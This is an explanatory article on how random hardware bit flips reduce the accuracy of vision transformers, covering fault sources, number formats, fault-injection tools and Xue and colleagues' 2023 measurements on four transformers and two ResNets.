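# How random bit flips in hardware arithmetic reduce the accuracy of vision transformers

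## Soft errors, number formats and the arithmetic of a vision transformer

A vision transformer is a neural network that recognises what a picture shows. It cuts the picture into small squares, turns each square into a list of numbers, and puts those lists through a long series of multiplications and additions to produce one score for each category it has learned. A chip performs billions of these operations for a single picture and holds every result as a string of bits, which are 0s and 1s. When a hardware fault flips a bit, the chip continues with the wrong number, often without warning. Most flips have no visible effect, but some change the answer, and the network's accuracy eventually collapses as flips become more frequent.

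A soft error is a temporary fault that changes data without damaging the chip, so writing the correct value back repairs it. Researchers usually model a soft error as a flipped bit. A hard fault, such as a broken connection, stays in place and can corrupt every calculation that passes through it.

### Where bit flips come from

Radiation was the first cause of random bit flips that engineers identified. Rauch's *Terrestrial Radiation Induced Soft Errors in Integrated Circuits* recounts how two Intel researchers, May and Woods, investigated random failures in one of the company's 1970s memory chips. In a 1978 paper, they traced the failures to alpha particles from uranium and thorium impurities in the chip's ceramic lid. An alpha particle leaves a trail of loose charge in the silicon, and if a memory cell collects enough of that charge, its contents change. Cleaner packaging did not eliminate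 these errors, because cosmic rays produce showers of neutrons in the atmosphere, and a neutron that hits an atomic nucleus inside a chip can release charged fragments with the same effect. With smaller transistors and lower voltages, a weaker disturbance is enough to flip a cell.

Low voltage can also cause errors without any particle. Signals travel more slowly through a circuit when the supply voltage drops, and if a signal has not settled when the clock ticks, the circuit records a wrong value. Maras, Chaidos and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting DNNs to Embrace Voltage Scaling Induced Errors via Accumulation-Aware Quantization*, simulated this in a systolic array, a grid of multiply-and-add units that pass data to their neighbours. Their units multiplied 8-bit numbers and added the products into 24-bit running totals. The fastest safe clock fell from 2.1 GHz at 0.7 volts to 1.3 GHz at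 0.5 volts. Almost all the errors were in the top seven bits of the running total, because the top bits of a sum are final only after every carry has arrived. When the simulation included manufacturing differences between transistors, errors began as low as the 12th bit. Low voltage also makes on-chip memory cells lose their safety margin and flip, according to *CREATE* (2026), a study of robot-control networks on low-voltage hardware.

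Some marginal chips pass their tests but still miscalculate occasionally. Meta (2025) estimated that such hardware causes about one undetected fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for bit flips from soft errors. Meta gave no time span for either figure, so the figures can be compared with each other but are not rates over time. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 23 defective graphics processors (GPUs) from ByteDance's training clusters. When the researchers repeated a calculation that had gone wrong, the worst devices failed every time, and the least error-prone failed about once in a hundred million repeats. Around 40% of the defects appeared about a year after installation, which suggests ageing. The memory's error-correcting codes did not catch the defects because the faults were in the arithmetic circuits.

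A recurring defect is not strictly a soft error, and it corrupts values in a different pattern. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated permanent faults in a data-centre GPU. About half of the corrupted outputs became zero. Among the values with ordinary bit flips, fewer than 40% had only one flipped bit, and high-order bits flipped less often than low-order bits, the reverse of the pattern at low voltage. Flipping single bits at random positions therefore simulates particle strikes reasonably well, but it simulates marginal chips and low voltage less accurately.

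Attackers can also flip bits deliberately, for example with row hammer, which reads the same rows of a memory chip so often that neighbouring cells lose their charge. An attacker can search for the few bits that do the most harm, whereas random faults land anywhere, mostly on bits that matter little. Results on deliberate attacks are therefore a poor guide to the effects of random faults. The discussion below covers only random flips.

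### From a picture to class scores

Most of this research uses the design from *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020). For example, its "Base" model with patches of 16 by 16 pixels, ViT-B/16, divides a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 patches. Each patch has three colour values per pixel, or 768 numbers in all. The network multiplies these by a matrix of learned weights to produce the patch's embedding, another list of 768 numbers. It then puts one extra list, the class token, at the front, and adds a learned position embedding to every list to record where each patch sat. The result is a table of 197 rows (the tokens) and 768 columns.

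This table passes through 12 layers of identical design. Each has two parts, attention and a feed-forward block. If z is the table that enters a layer, the layer computes:

z′ = attention(norm(z)) + z

z″ = feed-forward(norm(z′)) + z′

"Norm" is layer normalisation. For each token, it subtracts the mean of the 768 numbers, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. One enormous wrong number can therefore disturb the whole row by changing the mean and standard deviation used to normalise it. *CREATE* gives an example from a language model in which an error moved the mean from 5.36 to 9.93. The additions at the end of each line are residual connections, which add the old table to the new result and so carry forward any error in the old table.

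Attention lets each token gather information from the others. The network multiplies the table by three learned matrices to get queries (Q), keys (K) and values (V), and then computes:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

The product QKᵀ scores how well each token's query matches every token's key. Dividing the scores by √dₖ, where dₖ is the number of entries in a key, keeps them in a moderate range. Softmax then raises e to the power of each score and divides by the row's total, which gives positive weights that sum to 1. Each token's output is the average of the values under those weights. ViT-B/16 does this in 12 parallel heads with 64-entry keys, joins their outputs and multiplies the result by another learned matrix.

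Softmax limits the effect of a corrupted attention score. However large the score becomes, as long as it remains a valid number, it can at most give nearly all the weight to one token. Softmax does not limit errors in V, because V is multiplied by the attention weights after softmax.

The feed-forward block processes each token separately. It multiplies the token's 768 numbers by a matrix to get 3,072, applies a function called GELU to each, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to 768. GELU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero. A fault that makes a number hugely negative just before GELU therefore removes only that number's original contribution, whereas a hugely positive number reaches the second matrix almost unchanged.

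After the last layer, the network normalises the class token once more and multiplies it by a final matrix to produce one score per category (1,000 for ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs). The network predicts the category with the highest score.

Almost all of this work is general matrix multiplication (GEMM), in which every output is a sum of products. In the first step of the feed-forward block, for example, each output is the sum of 768 products. ViT-B/16 performs about 35.1 billion operations per image, or 17.6 billion multiplication-addition pairs, according to the counting formulas in *Elastic ViTs from Pretrained Models without Retraining* (2025). *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026), a comparison of networks for medical images, gives 17.61 billion pairs, against 4.13 billion for ResNet50, a widely used convolutional network. Applying the counting formulas to each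 step gives the following breakdown.

| Step in ViT-B/16 | Operations per picture (billions) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Patch embedding | 0.23 | 0.7% |
| Computing Q, K and V | 8.37 | 23.8% |
| Scores, QKᵀ | 0.72 | 2.0% |
| Softmax | 0.02 | 0.05% |
| Weighted average of V | 0.72 | 2.0% |
| Joining the heads | 2.79 | 7.9% |
| Feed-forward matrices | 22.31 | 63.5% |
| Class scores | 0.002 | under 0.01% |

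The formulas leave out GELU, layer normalisation and the residual additions, but these add few operations. GELU acts on about 7.3 million numbers per image, and even at ten operations each it would add only 0.2% to the total. A fault in a randomly chosen operation will therefore nearly always occur in a matrix multiplication, and more often than not in a feed-forward block.

### Number formats and the size of an error

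How far a flip moves a number depends on the bit and on the format. Networks usually train in a floating-point format such as FP32, which takes 32 bits per number. To save memory and energy, engineers often convert the finished network to int8, which stores whole numbers from −128 to 127 in 8 bits. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Fault Sensitivity Analysis of Vision Transformers Under Soft Errors*, use the standard conversion:

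q = clip(round(x / scale + zero point))

scale = (largest x − smallest x) / 255

Here x is the original number, q is the stored integer, and the zero point is the integer that stands for 0. "Clip" moves any value outside the range to the nearest end of it. If the weights in a layer run from −1.28 to 1.27, the scale is 0.01, the zero point is 0, and a weight of 0.05 is stored as the integer 5, or 00000101 in binary. Flipping the lowest bit changes the 5 to 4, so the weight becomes 0.04. Flipping the second-highest bit, worth 64, gives 69, or 0.69. The highest bit counts as −128, so flipping it gives −123, or −1.23. This jump of 128 steps, about half of the available range, is the largest error a single bit flip can cause in int8.

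Int8 networks, however, do some of their arithmetic in more than 8 bits. The product of two int8 numbers needs up to 16 bits, and the running total of many products needs more. The systolic arrays in the simulations by Maras and colleagues and in *CREATE* keep 24 bits, and software often keeps 32. A flip in the running total can change it by far more than any int8 value. Take a total of 6,000 that the chip will divide by 100 to get an int8 output of 60. A flip in the bit worth 16 turns 6,000 into 5,984, which still rounds to 60, so the error disappears. A flip in the bit worth 4,194,304 gives an output of about 42,000, which is clipped to 127, reducing the error from about 42,000 to 67. If the software converts the total to floating point without clipping it first, the whole error passes to the next step.

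FP32 works like scientific notation in base 2. One bit holds the sign, eight hold the exponent and 23 hold the mantissa, the digits after the leading 1:

value = (−1)^sign × 1.mantissa × 2^(exponent − 127)

The number 0.5 is 1.0 × 2⁻¹, so its exponent field holds 126 and its mantissa is all zeros. The table compares bit flips in 0.5 with bit flips in the int8 number 5. Bit 0 is the lowest bit of each format.

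| Format and value | Flipped bit | Value after the flip |
|---|---|---|
| int8, 5 | bit 0 | 4 |
| int8, 5 | bit 6 | 69 |
| int8, 5 | bit 7 (sign) | −123 |
| FP32, 0.5 | bit 0 (lowest of the mantissa) | 0.50000006 |
| FP32, 0.5 | bit 23 (lowest of the exponent) | 1.0 |
| FP32, 0.5 | bit 29 | about 2.7 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| FP32, 0.5 | bit 30 (highest of the exponent) | about 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| FP32, 0.5 | bit 31 (sign) | −0.5 |

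In FP32, flipping the lowest mantissa bit of 0.5 changes it by about 6 × 10⁻⁸, less than the rounding error that networks routinely tolerate. Flipping the top exponent bit of 0.5 adds 128 to the exponent field and gives a number close to the largest that FP32 can hold. The same flip turns 1.0 into infinity and 1.5 into NaN ("not a number"), which marks an invalid result and spreads through most later arithmetic.

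The harm from a bit flip depends as much on the original value as on the position of the bit. For any number with a magnitude below 2, the top exponent bit is 0, and flipping it makes the number enormous or invalid. For numbers with a magnitude of 2 or more, the bit is already 1, and flipping it shrinks the number to almost nothing, which does much less harm. *TreeFI* (2026), a method for sampling faults efficiently, uses this dependence to group values by how they respond to a flip.

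The top exponent bit is the most dangerous one to flip in an FP32 weight. Most weights in a trained network are small, and flipping that bit in a small weight can multiply it by 2¹²⁸. In *SENTRY*, Bhaduri, Taheri and colleagues (2026) flipped single bits in the FP32 weights of two small vision transformers. On the smaller one, a flip in the top exponent bit caused a serious loss of accuracy in 87% of 514 trials. On the larger one, none of 4,600 trials with mantissa bits caused such a loss. Int8 has no bit that can multiply a number by 2¹²⁸, but it also has few bits as harmless as the lowest mantissa bits in FP32.

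### Accuracy, fault injection and the bit error rate

The usual measure of damage is top-1 accuracy, the percentage of test images whose highest-scoring category is the correct one. A network can compute thousands of wrong numbers and keep its top-1 accuracy, as long as the correct category still scores highest.

Waiting for natural faults would take too long, so researchers cause them on purpose, which is called fault injection. In software fault injection, a program measures the network's accuracy on a set of test images, first without faults and then while flipping random bits. Studies differ in where they flip bits. *Soft Error Reliability Analysis of Vision Transformers* (Xue, Liu and colleagues, 2023) flips them in the results of single multiplications and additions, which is called operation-level injection. *DRIFT* (2026), a study of image-generating networks, flips them in the finished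 32-bit outputs of a layer, which is called neuron-level injection. A study by He and colleagues flips them in the stored int8 weights.

The bit error rate (BER) measures fault intensity as the number of flipped bits divided by the number of bits exposed to flipping. At a rate of 10⁻⁸, one exposed bit in a hundred million flips. Interpreting a BER requires knowing which bits are counted as exposed. Xue and colleagues count the bits of operation results, while He and colleagues and *Zero Memory Overhead Approach for Protecting Vision Transformer Parameters* (2025) count the bits of the weights.

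In ViT-B/16, the number of flips at a given error rate depends heavily on which bits are counted. If a chip keeps 16 bits for each product and 32 for each sum, the model's 17.6 billion multiply-add pairs expose about 845 billion bits per image, and a rate of 10⁻⁸ produces roughly 8,400 flips. If only the finished outputs of the matrix multiplications count, the same rate produces about eight flips in 24 million 32-bit values. The model's 86 million weights, at 8 bits each, would have about seven. The ranges that researchers test reflect this difference. Xue and colleagues vary their rate from 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁷, while He and colleagues vary theirs from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻². A network that stays accurate at a rate of 10⁻⁶ in its weights may therefore be no more robust than one that loses accuracy at 10⁻⁹ in its operations.

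A bit flip in the result of an operation affects only one image, while a flipped weight stays wrong for every image until the system reloads it.

A single bit error rate also doesn't specify which bit positions flip. Most studies give every bit the same chance. *CREATE* does this in its first experiments to measure the network's tolerance independently of any one chip, then switches to a table of error rates for each bit at each voltage. With equal chances, one flip in 32 hits the top exponent bit of an FP32 number. Low voltage concentrates flips in the top bits of the running totals, so the same bit error rate corresponds to much larger errors.

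## The operation-level fault injector and how it was checked

The fault injector used for the 2023 measurements on vision transformers was first built for convolutional networks. Xue, Huang and colleagues (2022), at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, wanted to know whether Winograd convolution, which needs fewer multiplications than the standard method, also makes a network less sensitive to soft errors. The common fault injectors would have given the same result for both methods, so in *Winograd Convolution* the group built one that flips bits inside the calculation. Xue and colleagues later applied it to transformers.

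### Tools that flip finished values

Most earlier tools change a network's values after a layer has finished computing them. One is PyTorchFI, an add-on by Mahmoud, Aggarwal and colleagues for PyTorch, a software library for writing and running neural networks. *PyTorchFI* defines a neuron as the result of multiplying a filter of weights by an equally large piece of the input and adding up the products. The tool attaches a small function, called a hook, to each convolution layer. PyTorch runs the hook whenever the layer finishes, and the hook overwrites the chosen neurons. To corrupt a weight, the tool edits the stored number before the network runs. The researchers flipped single bits in six int8 image classifiers more than 107 million times, and slightly under 1% of the flips changed the predicted category.

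*Ares* (Reagen, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) models faults in memory but not in arithmetic. It flips random bits in a network's weights, in its activations (neuron outputs) and in the hidden state that some speech networks carry from one moment to the next. Its bit error rate is the share of stored bits that flip. The researchers compared Ares with a real chip running a small network that reads handwritten digits. They lowered the voltage of the chip's weight memory, counted the resulting bit errors and gave Ares the same rate. The simulated classification errors differed from the measured ones by 12% on average.

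Beyer, Morozov and colleagues (2020), in *Fault Injectors for TensorFlow*, injected faults closer to the arithmetic by flipping bits in the outputs of mathematical operations. But an operation in TensorFlow, another neural-network library, is usually a whole step such as a matrix multiplication, and each number it outputs is already a sum of many products.

### Why Winograd convolution needed a finer tool

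A convolution layer slides a small filter, often 3 by 3 weights, across its input and computes a sum of products at every position. Winograd convolution gets the same sums from fewer products. The idea is easiest to follow in one dimension, with three weights (g₀, g₁, g₂) and four inputs (d₀ to d₃). The standard method computes two outputs with six multiplications:

y₀ = d₀g₀ + d₁g₁ + d₂g₂

y₁ = d₁g₀ + d₂g₁ + d₃g₂

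Winograd's method needs four:

m₁ = (d₀ − d₂) × g₀

m₂ = (d₁ + d₂) × (g₀ + g₁ + g₂)/2

m₃ = (d₂ − d₁) × (g₀ − g₁ + g₂)/2

m₄ = (d₁ − d₃) × g₂

y₀ = m₁ + m₂ + m₃

y₁ = m₂ − m₃ − m₄

The terms that contain only weights are the same for every image, so the software can compute them once in advance. In two dimensions, computing a 2 by 2 block of outputs takes 16 multiplications, compared with 36 for the standard method. It also takes 32 additions to prepare the inputs and 24 to recover the outputs.

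Standard and Winograd convolution produce identical outputs, so a tool that flips bits only in finished outputs cannot distinguish them, even though faults during the computation affect them differently. Winograd convolution has fewer products in which a flip can occur, but an error in the product m₂ or m₃ reaches both outputs, while an error in a standard product reaches only one.

Xue and colleagues tested this in 2022 on VGG19, a convolutional network, using 16-bit numbers and CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories. They varied the bit error rate from 7 × 10⁻¹¹ to 9 × 10⁻¹⁰. With neuron-level injection, the standard and Winograd versions had the same accuracy at every rate. With operation-level injection, the Winograd version kept more of its accuracy. Across four networks in 8-bit and 16-bit versions, the advantage reached 35%. In a longer follow-up, *Exploring Winograd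 Convolution for Cost-effective Neural Network Fault Tolerance*, Xue, Liu and colleagues (2023) reported up to 40%.

They attribute the gain mainly to the smaller number of operations, which means fewer flips at the same error rate. In any comparison made with this tool at a fixed rate, a network that does more arithmetic receives more flips, so its accuracy curve reflects both its workload and how well it tolerates each error.

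### One injection, step by step

The tool runs on PyTorch, and the group published the code on GitHub. The group usually converted its networks to 8-bit or 16-bit numbers before injecting faults.

For example, an output might be the sum of three products: 12 × 5 = 60, −7 × 9 = −63 and 20 × 4 = 80. The running total is −3 after the first addition and 77 after the second. Neuron-level injection can flip a bit only in the 77, while operation-level injection can also flip one in any of the products or in the −3. If it flips the bit worth 16 in the first product, the 60 becomes 44 and the output becomes 61. In a layer that adds up hundreds of products, nearly all of the bits that operation-level injection can flip are in intermediate results.

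Xue and colleagues specify only that the positions of the flips are random. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2023), from the same group, explain in more detail how their later tool, *MRFI*, chooses positions. Ares decides separately for each bit whether it flips, which would be impractical for ViT-B/16, whose operations expose hundreds of billions of bits per picture. MRFI instead calculates the expected number of flips and then chooses that many positions.

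At low fault rates, rounding the expected number of flips to a whole number can remove faults from the simulation entirely. For example, 10 million exposed values at a rate of 4 × 10⁻⁸ give an expected 0.4 flips, which always rounds to zero. MRFI can instead draw the number of flips from a Poisson distribution, which describes how often rare, independent events occur. In this example, about 67% of runs then have no flip, 27% have one and 6% have more. Huang and colleagues found that the Poisson method matched the results of bit-by-bit sampling.

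### Two definitions of the bit error rate

The 2022 paper defines the bit error rate as the probability of a bit flip in an operation, while the 2023 papers define it as the ratio of flipped bits to exposed bits. If each result has 32 bits, a probability of 10⁻⁹ per operation is about 3 × 10⁻¹¹ per bit. The two Winograd papers test the same four networks over the same range, from 0 to 10⁻⁷, so the group probably used one measure and described it in two ways. The MRFI formula for the expected number of flips has the same ambiguity, because it multiplies the rate by the number of neurons but not by the number of bits in each.

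Neither Winograd paper states how many bits a product or a running total has. The earlier estimate of 8,400 flips per picture for ViT-B/16 at a rate of 10⁻⁸ assumed 16-bit products and 32-bit totals. If the tool kept both at 8 bits, the same rate would mean about 2,800 flips. The difference matters little when comparing two networks with the same tool at the same rate, but it does matter when comparing that rate with the error rate of a real chip.

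### Converting operation rates to neuron rates

Operation-level and neuron-level studies often report fault rates that differ by a factor of a thousand or more. Xue and colleagues measured this gap in the 2023 Winograd paper by running both kinds of injection on the same networks. The accuracy curves had nearly the same shape, but the neuron-level curves lay at much higher fault rates.

| Network (Winograd version) | Neuron-level rate ÷ operation-level rate | Operations per neuron |
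|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | about 1,400 | about 1,200 |
| GoogleNet | about 1,600 | about 1,300 |

The two columns are close because similar numbers of flips do similar damage. There are 1,200 times as many operations as neurons, so the same number of flips gives a rate about 1,200 times lower per operation. The remaining gap of roughly a fifth means the neuron-level runs needed somewhat more flips for the same loss of accuracy, if operation results and neurons have equal bit widths.

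The conversion factor of 1,200 can be checked by hand. For a 32-by-32-pixel image, VGG19's convolution layers produce about 303,000 outputs. Winograd convolution computes these with about 358 million multiplications and additions, or nearly 1,200 per output. Standard convolution needs about 796 million, or 2,600 per output, so a conversion factor applies only to one network and one way of computing it.

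The same count for ViT-B/16 gives an average of roughly 1,500 operations per output. The average hides large differences between the steps:

| Step in ViT-B/16 | Operations per output | Share of outputs | Share of operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing Q, K and V | 1,536 | 23% | 24% |
| Scores, QKᵀ | 128 | 23% | 2% |
| Weighted average of V | 394 | 8% | 2% |
| Joining the heads | 1,536 | 8% | 8% |
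| First feed-forward matrix | 1,536 | 30% | 32% |
| Second feed-forward matrix | 6,144 | 8% | 32% |

Neuron-level injection would put almost a quarter of the flips in the attention scores, where softmax limits the damage. Operation-level injection puts only 2% there, and four times as many flips in the second feed-forward matrix as neuron-level injection does. Converting the rate corrects the number of flips but not their distribution, so the match in a transformer may not be as close as in VGG19 and GoogleNet.

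### Multiplications and additions

Xue and colleagues compared the sensitivity of multiplications and additions by injecting bit flips throughout a network while keeping all operations of one kind fault-free. In all four networks, for both standard and Winograd convolution, accuracy was higher with fault-free multiplications than with fault-free additions, so they concluded that flips in multiplications do more harm.

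It is not clear why flips in products and flips in running totals had different measured effects. The 2022 paper points out that an error in an input of a multiplication grows when the chip multiplies it by the other input. But the paper's tool flips bits in results, where this cannot happen. In the example above, flipping the bit worth 16 in the product 60 lowers the output by 16. Flipping the bit worth 16 in the running total of −3 gives −19, and the output is again 61. When product and total have the same width and scale, a flip in a given position does the same damage in either. The measured difference may come from the way the tool represents the two kinds of result, but this is hard to tell without knowing the widths.

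Real faults may also favour one kind of operation. In the low-voltage simulations by Maras and colleagues, almost all errors were in the top bits of the running total, which additions produce. The ranking from the Winograd papers is therefore better treated as a result about random flips in this simulation than as a rule for hardware.

When the group kept one layer of VGG19 fault-free at a time, protecting the middle layers restored the most accuracy, and the gain roughly followed the number of multiplications in the layer. The 16-bit networks were more vulnerable than the 8-bit ones because a flip changes a 16-bit number by more on average.

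Xue and colleagues used these rankings to choose which operations to protect with triple modular redundancy, in which the hardware performs a calculation three times and takes the majority result. They set the error rate so that VGG19 lost 30% accuracy, then protected operations until accuracy returned to 70%, close to the fault-free 72.6%. Winograd convolution reduced the overhead of this protection by 55.77% on average compared with standard convolution. Choosing operations by their measured sensitivity in the Winograd version rather than the standard one reduced it by another 17.24%.

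### The comparison with a simulated accelerator

Two software injectors can agree without accurately reproducing hardware faults, so Xue and colleagues also compared their tool with Saca-FI, which is closer to hardware. Saca-FI injects faults into a simulated systolic array, so it includes the path that data takes through the chip. They modified it to measure a network's accuracy and ran both tools on a floating-point version of VGG16 with photographs from ImageNet. The accuracy curves were similar both when they repeated one picture many times and when they used different pictures.

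The operation-level tool does not simulate faults in control logic, the circuits that direct the arithmetic units. Xue and colleagues therefore left out the faults that crash the control logic in Saca-FI. This makes the comparison fair, but the agreement covers only faults in the data.

Even a single data fault in hardware can corrupt more than one result. *FIdelity* (He, Balaprakash and Li, 2020) traces how far faults spread in accelerators, the specialised chips that run neural networks. These chips save energy by using the same input or weight for several calculations, so one flip in the small circuit that holds the value can corrupt several neurons. A flip in a running total or a finished output affects only one neuron, which is the case that operation-level injection imitates well. Control faults can corrupt anything from a few neurons to a whole layer, for example when the flip changes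 the setting for the layer's number format. The paper calls the usual software method, which flips one bit in one value that the program can access, highly inaccurate for faults in logic circuits.

The Saca-FI comparison also used a network quite different from the ones the group later tested with the tool. It used a floating-point version of VGG16, a convolutional network, whereas the four vision transformers use int8. In the Winograd experiments, the injector covered only convolution layers. For transformers, Xue and colleagues extended it to matrix multiplications and to the multiplications and additions inside softmax and GELU, and they cited the earlier comparisons as verification. If a chip computes softmax and GELU another way, for example by looking up stored values, the simulated flips would hit operations that the chip never performs.

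The tool's practical advantage over detailed hardware simulation is speed. On three ResNet networks of different sizes, a run with operation-level injection took 1.07 times as long as a fault-free run and 1.03 times as long as neuron-level injection. Because the slowdown is so small, the tool probably lets PyTorch compute most of the layer as usual, using the graphics processor's fast matrix routines, and works out only the effect of the chosen flips. Performing every multiplication and addition separately would be slower because it would give up those routines. Xue and colleagues describe the method as an approximate implementation of soft errors.

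### MRFI, the group's later tool

With MRFI, the group returned to injecting faults into neurons and weights. Like PyTorchFI, MRFI changes values through hooks and does not simulate the arithmetic inside a layer, so it cannot distinguish Winograd from standard convolution either. It does give users more control over the experiment. They describe the faults in a separate file, with different settings for each layer if needed, and don't have to change the network's code. One component converts the numbers to the chosen format, another selects the positions, and a third applies the error, which can be a flipped bit, a fixed value or random noise.

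The choice of number format can change the result of a fault study by orders of magnitude. In *Statistical Modeling of Soft Error Influence on Neural Networks*, Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022) compare two earlier studies. Accuracy fell sharply at a bit error rate of 10⁻⁷ in one study, but began to fall only above 10⁻⁵ in the other. They attribute the difference mainly to how each study converted its networks to low-precision numbers.

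MRFI can also record how an error spreads. In one test, Huang and colleagues flipped a single bit in the output of VGG11's first layer and averaged the effects over 10,000 images. The number of neurons with wrong values grew quickly from layer to layer, until it included nearly all the neurons in the last layers, but accuracy was unchanged at 76.49%. The number of wrong values is therefore a poor measure of the damage, and the size of the errors is a better one.

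Huang and colleagues also compared MRFI with Saca-FI, again on a floating-point VGG16. In both tools, most of the classification errors came from flips in the high exponent bits, and accuracy fell in a similar way as the number of flips rose. They attribute the remaining differences mostly to the movement of data through the simulated chip, since MRFI treats all values equally. Both operation-level and neuron-level tools roughly matched Saca-FI on the same type of network, so this comparison does not show that operation-level injection is more realistic. The reason to use operation-level injection is to study questions that cannot be studied by injecting faults into finished outputs, such as how much the method of calculation matters.

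## The 2023 measurement on four vision transformers

Xue and colleagues used their injector to flip bits inside the calculations of vision transformers, raising the bit error rate step by step and recording each network's accuracy. They then held the rate fixed and kept one part of the network fault-free at a time, which showed where flips do the most harm.

### The six networks

The group tested four vision transformers and, for comparison, two convolutional networks, both ResNets. ViT-B is the Base model described earlier. Swin-T starts from much smaller patches and lets each token attend only to its neighbours inside a window. Between its four stages it merges groups of four tokens into one, so later layers handle fewer tokens with longer lists of numbers. DeepViT-S regenerates its attention maps to keep them from becoming too similar in deep networks. CaiT-XXS-24 processes the patches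 alone for 24 layers, then adds the class token and uses two more layers to gather the result into it.

| Network | Layers | Attention heads | Numbers per token | Patch size (pixels) | Multiply-add pairs per picture (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 12 | 12 | 768 | 16 × 16 | 17.6 |
| Swin-T | 2, 2, 6, 2 | 3, 6, 12, 24 | 96 in the first stage | 4 × 4 | 4.5 |
| DeepViT-S | 16 | 12 | 396 | 16 × 16 | about 6 |
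| CaiT-XXS-24 | 24 + 2 | 4 | 192 | 16 × 16 | 2.5 |
| ResNet18 | 18 | – | – | – | 1.8 |
| ResNet50 | 50 | – | – | – | 4.1 |

The last column is calculated from the networks' dimensions, assuming images of 224 by 224 pixels. Xue and colleagues report an image size of 256 by 256. If ViT-B processed the whole image instead of the usual 224-pixel crop, it had 256 patches and did about a third more arithmetic.

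All six networks ran in int8. The researchers drew 10,000 pictures at random from ImageNet and varied the bit error rate in the operation results from 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁷.

### How accuracy falls

The six curves have the same general shape, with accuracy staying level or slipping a little at low error rates and falling steeply past a certain rate. ResNet18 begins to lose accuracy at an error rate of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, and Swin-T and CaiT-XXS-24 begin to at about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰. Accuracy then drops to zero quickly for both ResNets and declines more gradually for the transformers.

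At an error rate of 2 × 10⁻⁸, the accuracy of Swin-T, DeepViT-S and CaiT-XXS-24 was close to zero even when the researchers corrected out-of-range results from softmax and GELU. Swin-T and CaiT-XXS-24 therefore went from near their error-free accuracy to almost none as the error rate rose roughly twentyfold.

Xue and colleagues conclude that vision transformers are more resilient than ResNets at the same bit error rate. The advantage is larger in flips per picture than the threefold gap in the error rates at which accuracy starts to fall, because a network that does more arithmetic takes more flips at the same error rate. Swin-T performs two and a half times as many multiply-add pairs as ResNet18, so it takes seven or eight times as many flips per picture before its accuracy starts to fall. CaiT-XXS-24 takes about four times as many as ResNet18.

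The conclusion is weaker for the original design. Accuracy starts to fall later in what the researchers call enhanced vision transformers, and both of their examples are newer than ViT-B.

Self-attention may not be the cause of the advantage either, because training also affects resilience. In *ALBERTA* (2023), Liu, Singh and colleagues flipped single bits in the layer outputs of ViT-Base and DeiT-base, which have essentially the same structure. DeiT was trained partly to reproduce another network's answers (distillation). In every layer, a flip was more likely to change ViT-Base's prediction than DeiT-base's, and the NVIDIA team attributed the difference to the networks' learned weights. They used FP32 numbers and only flips that left a value within its normal range, so their figures do not transfer to the int8 curves. But if training alone can make two near-identical networks differ in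 resilience, the gap between ResNet18 and Swin-T, which differ in training, structure and size, is weak evidence about attention in particular.

### The vulnerability factor

To compare the parts of a network, Xue and colleagues use the vulnerability factor, the accuracy that the network regains when one component alone runs without faults:

vulnerability factor = accuracy with only that component fault-free − accuracy with faults everywhere

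In a made-up example, a network scores 80% without faults and 60% at the chosen error rate. If its feed-forward blocks run without faults while bit flips still occur everywhere else, it scores 74%, so the feed-forward factor is 14 points. If only the attention part runs without faults, it scores 68%, so the attention factor is 8 points.

The two factors add up to 22 points, although the network lost only 20, because accuracy falls faster as flips accumulate. Removing some flips from either component recovers the steepest part of the fall, so both factors include it. At much higher error rates, every factor shrinks because fixing one component leaves enough flips elsewhere to make the output wrong. A vulnerability factor is therefore meaningful only at a stated error rate. Xue and colleagues chose three rates for each network, those that reduced its accuracy by 10%, 20% and 30%, because protection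 could repair losses of that size with reasonable overhead.

A component can have a large factor because it does much of the arithmetic, even if flips in it are no more harmful than flips elsewhere. In the example, suppose that the feed-forward blocks do 64% of the arithmetic and that every flip does equal harm. Running those blocks without faults then has the same effect as running the whole network at 36% of the error rate, so the amount of arithmetic alone explains the 14 points. Liu and colleagues separate the two influences by defining a layer's vulnerability as the probability that a fault corrupts its output, which they take to be proportional to its number of multiply-add pairs, multiplied by the probability that the corrupted output changes the answer.

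Some later researchers use the same name for a different measure. *Fine-Grained Fault Sensitivity Analysis of Vision Transformers Under Soft Errors* defines the vulnerability factor as the accuracy lost when faults strike only one component. In the example, this would give 12 points for the feed-forward blocks and 6 for attention, instead of 14 and 8. The two measures can differ much more when one component has too few flips to lower accuracy noticeably on its own. That component scores nearly zero on the later measure, even if protecting it in a network full of faults would regain several points.

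### Layer by layer

For the layer-wise test, Xue and colleagues treated each transformer block, with its attention and feed-forward parts, as one layer. The factors varied from layer to layer, but less than in the ResNets. They suggest this is probably because self-attention uses the whole image in every layer and the layers do similar amounts of arithmetic.

The even spread of arithmetic across layers may account for much of this. All 12 layers of ViT-B perform the same calculations on the same number of tokens, so each receives a twelfth of the flips. Later layers of Swin-T process fewer tokens, but each token is a longer list of numbers, so the work per layer falls by only about 7% from the first stage to the last, from 376 million multiply-add pairs to 351 million. Most convolution layers in ResNet18 perform about 116 million pairs, but the three that shrink the picture perform half as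 many. Layer sizes vary far more in VGG19, which Xue and colleagues had studied earlier. They found that the results of protecting different VGG19 layers differed by up to 27 points with standard convolution and up to 12 points with Winograd convolution.

Two of the transformers should depart from an even profile in their final layers. ViT-B predicts from the class token alone, so the last feed-forward block's output for the other 196 tokens is unused. Only about a sixth of the last layer's arithmetic, mainly the keys and values, can affect the prediction, so flips in the rest do no harm. CaiT-XXS-24's two final layers update only the class token and do about a seventh of the arithmetic of an ordinary layer.

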